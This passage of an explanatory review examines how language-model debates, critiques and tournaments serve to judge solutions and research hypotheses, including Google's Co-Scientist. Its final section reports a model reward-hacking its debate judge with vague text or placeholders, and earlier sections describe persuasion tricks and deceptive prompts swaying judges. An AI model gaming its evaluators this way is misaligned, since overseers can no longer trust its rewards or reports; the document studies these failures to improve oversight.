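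The team screened the altered debates with six language models as judges before showing them to people. A debate passed if at least one model switched its verdict towards the altered side and none switched away from it. The team regenerated the debates that failed.

Each of 369 people then judged one debate. The techniques shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This is half the effect of switching a technique from one debater to the other, which changed a side's share of the verdicts by about 17 points. The estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant. Length had the largest estimate, but the longer arguments also included an extra relevant reason with supporting facts, so judges may have been responding to the added evidence.

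The 8.6-point effect applies to screened arguments, not to debates in general. Attempts that changed no model's verdict never reached the human judges, so simply telling a debater to use jargon would probably have a smaller effect. A system that writes many speeches and keeps the most convincing ones, as in the best-of-four experiments, screens its arguments in a similar way, so the result is more relevant to debaters optimised to win than to debaters prompted once. The screening was also loose, since one changed verdict out of six could be chance.

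The techniques worked for both sides, so the study doesn't show that lies beat the truth. When two copies of a model debate with the same prompt, their techniques may cancel out. The danger is greater if the debater for the wrong candidate relies more on the techniques because it has less real evidence.

Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. But each story had a fixed speaking order, so the comparison is between two stories and two others, and differences between them could explain part of the gap. Judges who correctly identified which side used a technique chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they were asked about techniques after giving their verdict, so some judges may have accused a side of using one because they had already rejected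 that side.

### Evolving debaters to persuade

Competition to persuade can also make judges more accurate, as Khan and colleagues found with stronger debaters. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, extended this finding by evolving instructions for debaters. They started with 35 prompts in seven families, such as rationality, authority and emotional appeal. Copies of a model that followed these prompts debated questions about stories the judge couldn't see, in a Swiss tournament that let each prompt argue both sides. In each family, the lower-rated half dropped out and a model wrote variations on the rest, for 20 generations. (A family of deliberately inept prompts kept its worst members instead.)

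The researchers ran this process with two goals. Under the persuasion goal, a prompt's rating rose when it won debates, whether or not its answer was right. Under the truth goal, two prompts formed a team, and their rating rose when the judge chose the right answer. The researchers then compared the judge's accuracy on the questions used during evolution with its accuracy on new ones. The gap was up to 13.94% smaller for prompts evolved to persuade, and the judge was at least as accurate on new questions with these prompts as with those evolved for truth.

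A possible reason is that a prompt can do well on a few familiar questions by steering the judge to the known answers, while persuading an opponent's judge takes arguments that work more widely. The persuasion goal also needs no answer key, so a tournament system could evolve its debaters on unsolved problems.

But the evidence is limited. The 13.94% figure is the best case across several model sizes and question sets, some with as few as three questions. A smaller gap isn't useful in itself, since a prompt that did badly on all questions would have a small one too. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.89 between a prompt's rating and the judge's accuracy, but this comes from ten questions and includes the inept prompts, which would raise the correlation even if ratings were a poor guide to accuracy among the good ones. In one run, prompts based on deception overtook those based on rationality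 in the last two generations. As in Khan and colleagues' experiment, the judge couldn't see the story, which favours debate.

### Scoring a solution by its most damaging critique

Another way to counter the selection effect is to make each solution survive criticism before choosing one. Arcadia Alignment tested this in 2026 with a nested form of best-of-N. The model samples N solutions and M critiques of each, and the judge gives a probability J(a, c) that solution a is correct after reading critique c. Each solution's score is the lowest probability that any of its critiques produces, and the system returns the solution with the highest score:

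a* = arg max over a of [ min over c of J(a, c) ].

If each solution keeps only its lowest score across critiques, a persuasive wrong solution wins only if none of its critiques exposes the mistake. But taking the minimum creates a second selection effect, because the most damaging critique may be a false objection that the judge believes. Suppose the judge scores a correct solution 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 after four separate critiques, and a wrong one 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. The minimum favours the wrong solution by 0.4 to 0.2, while the average favours the correct one by 0.7 to 0.5. The minimum does better when only one critic finds a fatal error. If the wrong solution scored 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0, and the correct one 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, the average would pick the wrong one.

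Arcadia Alignment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write 50 solutions to each of 28 problems in programming, grid puzzles and formal proofs, and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker model judged them with a one-word verdict. The main tests used problems that Sonnet solved at most 60% of the time.

When the system chose programs by the judge's score without critiques, a larger pool raised the score of the chosen program but lowered its chance of being correct. With critiques, a larger pool raised accuracy. Critiques also helped on the formal proofs. On the puzzles, the judge's score alone improved accuracy by 20 points. Extra thinking by the solver worked less well than debate on programs and puzzles, but better on proofs.

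Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques, however, made no significant difference compared with averaging over all 50. According to a follow-up comment under the post, most of the benefit comes from averaging. The sample was too small to rule out a modest advantage for choosing the most damaging one. With 16 solutions and ten critiques of each, this approach also takes 160 critic calls and 160 judge calls, compared with 90 calls for a knockout with debate. Generating the experiment's full set of solutions, critiques and rebuttals cost about $500 per problem.

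Stronger critiques helped on half of the ten programming problems, usually because they found an input on which the program failed. One program used the formula NM(NM + N − 1) for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a star with N arms of length M. For N = 2 and M = 1, the formula gives 6. One critic also got 6, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. Another critic got 4 and called the formula wrong, and the judge's estimate dropped to zero. The true value is 5, because the walk takes one step to the end of one arm and then an average of four more to reach the end of the other. The second critic was right that the formula was wrong, but the judge had no room to check the critic's own incorrect number because it answers in one word.

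### How well the remedies work

Adding judges gives small gains. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, a vote among the three leading models was right on 93.3% of pairs, about one point above the models' average accuracy. Adding five small open models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the number of independent votes the panel was equivalent to, from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised its accuracy only from 90.0% to 91.5%. On the seven panels tested in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), no jury was reliably more accurate than its best member. If a system has some problems with known answers, it may do as well by using them to find its best judge and then using only that judge.

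A stricter rule is to use judges from different model families and accept a solution only if every judge accepts it. In Zhou's code experiment, which used two Qwen judges and one Gemma judge, the best single judge accepted 26% of wrong programs, and 16% were accepted by all three. If the judges had made errors independently at the same rates, about 7% would have been accepted by all three. The rule also rejects more correct solutions, and it offers less protection against answers optimised to convince. After Zhou trained a model to satisfy its own judgements on word problems, 55% of its wrong answers were accepted by all the judges in a panel from three families.

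Judging a match in both orders can't correct a mistake the judge makes both times. Kenton and colleagues found that it didn't significantly improve average accuracy. Swapping who speaks first is a separate precaution that requires a new debate unless the debaters write simultaneously.

The largest measured effect came from making the judge write its own answer before assessing the candidate's. On word problems that the judge could usually solve, this cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72% to 1%. On code, it reduced the gap between the larger judge's pass rate and the true pass rate from 38 points to 23. It made the smallest judge slightly worse on code, because that judge's own solutions were mostly wrong. The method also fails when the judge makes the same mistake as the candidate. On the problem about k, a copy of the model is more likely to write the wrong answer, 552, than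 240, and would then favour the wrong candidate with more confidence.

**Evidence the judge can check.** In Liu and colleagues' study, people who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others who gave explanations. This is only a correlation, since people may have cited physical evidence more often when the case was clearer. When an answer is a program, software can run it on the input a critic names and report the output. Someone still has to work out the correct output, and both critics got that wrong in the random-walk example.

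In the example with polished mistakes, using 64 candidates instead of 1,024 would raise accuracy from 76% to 89% and save 960 matches. Developers can look for the best pool size by running tournaments of different sizes on problems with known answers, but if they test on easier problems, the size they choose may be too large for hard ones.

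## Ranking research hypotheses by debate

Software can test a critic's objection to a program in seconds, but testing a hypothesis about a disease may take months of laboratory work. A scientist with 100 hypotheses therefore has to choose a few to pursue. Google's Co-Scientist helps with that choice by running a tournament among the hypotheses. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, and the current version of the paper includes its prompts and an outline of its code.

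A scientist states a research goal in ordinary language. Gemini 2.0 agents, each with its own instructions, then write hypotheses, review them, compare them in pairs and write new versions of the best ones.

### One hypothesis in the tournament

The paper's running example is about amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles. The system proposed that stress inside a cell chemically alters two proteins in the pores of the cell's nucleus. The altered proteins would hold on to a third protein, TDP-43, and disrupt the movement of molecules in and out of the nucleus.

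Before a hypothesis enters the tournament, a reviewing agent looks for obvious flaws, searches the literature, and checks each of the hypothesis's assumptions. In this case, the agent objected that the hypothesis didn't explain why the process would harm motor neurons more than other cells. Hypotheses that look unsafe don't enter the tournament.

Each new hypothesis starts with an Elo rating of 1,200. The system tends to match similar hypotheses with each other, and it gives priority to new and highly rated ones. In one of the team's tests, similar hypotheses also tended to be close in quality, so pairing them probably produces many of the close matches in which judges are least reliable.

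A match between low-rated hypotheses is a single comparison. The model reads both hypotheses and their reviews, gives a short reason and names the better one. Matches between top-rated hypotheses are debates of several turns. The system saves compute by debating only the hypotheses that the scientist is likely to see. But a good hypothesis can remain in the lower ranks if it loses single comparisons.

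Another agent writes new hypotheses based on the leading ones, for example by combining two, simplifying one or filling a gap in its reasoning. Each new version is added alongside the original, goes through review, starts at a rating of 1,200 and has to win its own matches, so a bad revision can't displace a good hypothesis. If one match can move a rating by at most 32 points, a new version needs about 18 straight wins against opponents rated 1,600 to overtake them, which is a good reason to give newcomers priority.

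The system also collects the criticisms that recur in reviews and debates and adds them to the agents' prompts. In the ALS example, these criticisms included the objection about motor neurons, which later hypotheses could address. The scientist can add hypotheses and reviews during the run. The run ends when it reaches a limit on hypotheses or matches, and the scientist receives a ranked list and an overview of the leading ideas.

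### A debate in one prompt

In the top ranks, a single run of the model writes each debate. The prompt asks it to simulate "a panel of domain experts engaged in a structured discussion". The experts start without a preference. They summarise both hypotheses and their reviews, then ask questions and look for weaknesses. The discussion usually lasts three to five turns, with a maximum of ten, and ends with the number of the better hypothesis.

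The code outline describes two scientists, "one defending HypothesisA and one defending HypothesisB", but in the printed prompt nobody has to defend either hypothesis. Gottweis and colleagues cite Khan and colleagues' experiments when they introduce the debates. Those experiments used separate debaters, so they are weak evidence of what a simulated panel adds.

The paper includes a shortened match between the hypothesis about nuclear pores and the hypothesis that the cell's stress response starts the disease. One expert asks whether trapping TDP-43 at the pores differs from the protein's well-studied tendency to end up in the wrong part of the cell. Another asks proponents of the stress hypothesis for evidence, although the panel has none. The experts choose the pore hypothesis because it is more focused and standard experiments could test it. Those are good reasons to test it first, but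 they don't make it more likely to be true.

### Tests with known answers

To test whether higher ratings mean better answers, Gottweis and colleagues ran Co-Scientist on GPQA diamond, the hardest subset of the graduate-level science questions described earlier. They treated each question as a research goal and grouped the system's answers into 50-point rating bands. Accuracy rose with the rating. Higher-ranked answers to the same question were also more accurate on average, so differences in question difficulty don't fully explain the pattern.

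The top-rated answer was correct on 78.4% of the questions. That figure reflects the whole system, including its web searches, reviews and rewriting, so we can't tell from it how much the tournament contributed. The paper doesn't compare it with a majority vote, which would have been easy to add because the team had already generated 32 ordinary Gemini 2.0 answers to every question as a reference.

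The team tested the debate prompt more directly, on pairs with exactly one correct idea. They compared it with the simple prompt used for low-ranked matches:

| Judge | 2,000 general matches | 1,800 matches between highly rated ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Level | Debate better |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Debate better | Debate better |

This is encouraging, because highly rated wrong ideas are the most important ones for a tournament to catch. The result also differs from Kenton and colleagues' finding that debate hurt the performance of a judge as capable as the debaters. But a simulated panel has no separate debater trying to win with the wrong idea, which is one of the main ways debate can mislead a judge.

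The debate prompt may also do better than the simple prompt just because it makes the model write more, with several turns of discussion instead of a concise reason. Gottweis and colleagues don't equalise the compute or test a simple prompt with equally long reasoning. But they ran each prompt four times per match, so they could use their data to check whether four simple comparisons are as good as one debate.

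The matches between highly rated ideas may also have been harder for the simple prompt than for the debate prompt. A wrong idea usually has to win some comparisons made with the simple prompt to reach the top ranks, so the sample may contain ideas that were already misjudged with that prompt. The size of this effect is hard to guess, because those ideas would also have had to keep their high rank through debates.

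The debate prompt also reduced position bias. In a test of 2,000 matches, Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the second idea with the simple prompt, and the debate prompt almost eliminated this preference. Position bias matters most when a system judges each pair in only one order.

### What the reviews contribute

The panel reads a review of each hypothesis, but the review's score only weakly predicted correctness. On GPQA, a correct answer had about a 64% chance of scoring higher than a wrong one, compared with 50% for random scoring. Letting the reviewer search the web raised this only to 65%.

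Search made a much larger difference to judgements of novelty. The team gave the reviewer 200 ideas from papers published after the model's training data ended. Without search, it rated their novelty at 6.14 out of 10 on average, although all had already been published. With search, the average fell to 2.38. A panel that argues only from the model's memory could not find those papers.

The evidence for rewriting is weaker. On 134 questions where a rewritten answer ranked first, the best original answer was correct 70.9% of the time and the best rewritten answer 75.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a 2-point loss to an 11-point gain.

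### Why rising ratings are weak evidence

Gottweis and colleagues use the ratings to argue that Co-Scientist's hypotheses improve as it spends more compute. For 203 research goals, they divided the hypotheses into ten groups by when the system produced them. Both the highest rating and the average of the top ten rose over time. On 15 biomedical goals, they also entered experts' best guesses and answers from five other models in the tournament, and Co-Scientist's hypotheses eventually rated higher than all of them.

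But a rating records only how often the judge preferred a hypothesis to its rivals. The judge runs on the same model that wrote the hypotheses, and its recurring criticisms go into the prompts for writing new ones. Ratings would therefore rise even if the system were only learning to match the judge's preferences. For example, if the judge often marks hypotheses down for lacking an experimental plan, later ones will include longer plans and win more matches, even if they are no more likely to be true.

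For example, a hypothesis proposing the drug KIRA6 as a treatment for acute myeloid leukaemia ends with a note that its wider choice of cells and other additions "address the feedback from the previous version". These additions may well have improved the hypothesis, but a higher rating couldn't show whether it was better or merely addressed the reviewer's comments.

Four models, two of them from OpenAI, also acted as judges, and each ranked Co-Scientist's outputs on the 15 goals above those of three other models. The result is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of Gemini alone, although leading models make many of the same errors when judging.

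### Experts and laboratory tests

For 11 of the goals, the experts who had set them also ranked outputs from Co-Scientist and three other models, without knowing which system had produced each one. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst. If the experts had ranked at random, it would have averaged 2.5 in expectation, and 2.36 or better nearly 40% of the time. It also scored highest for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09). Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluations are too small for reliable conclusions.

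In a separate evaluation, nine cancer specialists gave high marks to most of 78 proposals for using existing drugs against new cancers. But another specialist had already removed the implausible proposals, and the reviewers had no proposals from other systems to compare them with.

Laboratory experiments don't depend on the judge's taste at all. These are the main results:

| Task | What the researchers tested | Result |
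|---|---|---|
| Existing drugs for leukaemia | Five drugs that experts chose with the help of 30 top-ranked suggestions | Three inhibited leukaemia cells |
| Drugs with no earlier evidence in leukaemia | Three that experts chose | One, KIRA6, inhibited leukaemia cells |
| Targets for treating liver fibrosis | Three top-ranked targets that experts chose | Drugs for two of them reduced fibrosis in lab-grown liver tissue |
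| How certain genetic elements spread between bacterial species | The top-ranked hypothesis | It matched a finding the researchers had not yet published |

The system and the experts together found several ideas that worked in the laboratory. We can't tell from these experiments whether the tournament ranked the better ideas higher, because nobody tested low-ranked hypotheses for comparison and experts made the final choice in three of the four tasks. A better test would give the experts a mix of high-ranked and low-ranked hypotheses with the ratings hidden, then compare how often each kind succeeded.

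The bacterial result is the most direct evidence for the ranking, because Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis matched the answer the researchers already knew. They had asked how the same genetic elements, which can carry genes for antibiotic resistance, come to appear in different species. The top hypothesis was that the elements use the tails of different viruses to enter new hosts. This is only one case, though, and the researchers chose a question that they knew had a clear answer.

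A laboratory success doesn't always confirm the hypothesis behind it, as the drug KIRA6 shows. KIRA6 was predicted to be especially effective against cells with a particular mutation, and its main target was the cell line MOLM-13. Halving the growth of those cells took a concentration of 1,750 nanomolar, about ten times the 180 nanomolar needed for the non-leukaemia cells used as a control. The drug succeeded against another leukaemia cell line, KG-1a, where 10 nanomolar was enough. It may still be worth studying, but the prediction that led to its selection for the experiment was wrong.

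### How well models judge research ideas

Larger studies have compared models' judgements of research ideas with people's. *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 6,000 votes from 105 computer science researchers. For each vote, a researcher compared two proposals that unnamed systems had written from the same titles and abstracts, then chose a winner, a tie or "both bad".

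When at least two researchers judged the same pair, they agreed on overall quality only 56.8% of the time. Even so, the ranking of systems hardly changed when the team left out half of the voters. That ranking averages over many proposals, which a tournament for a single research goal can't do.

The best of 14 model judges matched the researchers' overall preferences 72.56% of the time, and most scored below 70%. If a judge agreed with experts at the best model's rate in each match of a 16-hypothesis knockout, the experts' favourite would win the knockout only 28% of the time. The figure could be higher, because an outstanding hypothesis should be easier to recognise than the better hypothesis in a typical pair.

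Models agreed with the researchers least on feasibility. They had trouble spotting proposals that sounded plausible but had weak methods. That is a concern for Co-Scientist, whose panel chose between the two ALS hypotheses based largely on which would be easier to test.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues also found that elaborate systems for producing ideas don't reliably beat a single model. They built five such systems on DeepSeek V3.2. One, AI-Researcher, scored 177 rating points higher than the model alone, which corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons. The other four scored lower than the model alone.

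In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) used debate to write proposals rather than rank them. Their system, InsightAgents, gives three agents summaries of different lines of research. The agents develop one proposal together, with a moderator and a critic. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 compared the system's proposals with those of three other systems on 100 topics in language processing.

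Both judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, ranked InsightAgents first on average but ranked a rival system, AI Scientist-v2, higher on feasibility. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked InsightAgents first for clarity, while Claude Opus 4.8 ranked AI Scientist-v2 higher. A tournament that gave clarity much weight could therefore return a different winner depending on which model was the judge.

Two researchers also ranked the proposals on ten topics. The model judges and the researchers preferred opposite proposals in no more than 10% of comparisons, but in many of the others one side called a tie and the other had a preference. The models gave the same verdict as the researchers about 64% of the time, while the two researchers matched each other only 44% of the time. A low rate of opposite preferences is not enough for a knockout, because a judge that called every comparison a tie would have a rate of zero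 but never pick a winner.

Ma and colleagues also tested what the discussion contributed. They gave all three summaries to a single agent, which wrote and revised a proposal in one response. Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the single agent's proposals to the full system's 33% of the time on average across five criteria, with ties counted as half. The single agent did especially badly on novelty (19%) and expected effectiveness (12%). But the full system used several rounds of calls, so the comparison doesn't separate the value of discussion from that of extra work.

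Removing the literature search made almost no difference to the judge's choices: it preferred proposals written without the search 49.5% of the time. But those proposals cited fewer papers, and the papers they cited dated from 2021 on average instead of 2026. A judge that reads only the proposal can easily miss this kind of weakness, as Co-Scientist's reviewer did when it couldn't search.

### Debate as a training reward

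Selecting the best of many ideas can exploit a judge's weaknesses, and training a model to satisfy the judge can exploit them much more. In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to propose research ideas, using a debate to decide which ideas earned a reward.

The training questions came from published machine-learning papers. For each question, the model proposed several ideas. Two analysts, both instances of another model, discussed whether an idea matched the main contribution of the original paper, and a third instance read their exchange and gave a reward of 1 or 0. In one example, an analyst first rejected an idea because it left out several details, but accepted it after the other pointed out that the central method was the same.

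This judge sees the original paper's abstract and uses it as an answer key. Salimi and colleagues chose this design because models are better at recognising similarity than novelty. The design makes the reward more reliable, but it gives no reward to a good idea that differs from the published one.

Even though the judge could see the abstract, it was easy to fool at first. The model learned to write very long or very vague ideas, or to write the placeholder "... the answer part ..." instead of an idea. The judge filled in the missing idea from the abstract, compared its own text with the abstract, and rewarded the match.

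The team tried more than 50 prompting strategies for the judge and tested versions on 177 ideas that seven experts had labelled. When a single model call gave the reward, the experts had labelled 85% of the rewarded ideas as genuine matches. The figure rose to 90.6% with one analyst and to 100% with the full debate.

The perfect score probably overstates the judge's reliability. The team used the same 177 ideas to compare and refine its designs, so some of the improvement may be specific to that set. The sample is also small. If the judge had rewarded 60 of the ideas without a mistake, for example, its true error rate among rewarded ideas could still be as high as 5%. The score also doesn't count good matches that the judge rejected. Those rejections matter less in training than false rewards, but they could eliminate the best candidate in a tournament.

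Salimi and colleagues report that experts rated the trained model's ideas above those of other systems. This supports using debate during training to check ideas against a known answer. But when Co-Scientist compares two explanations of ALS, there is no published abstract to check them against.
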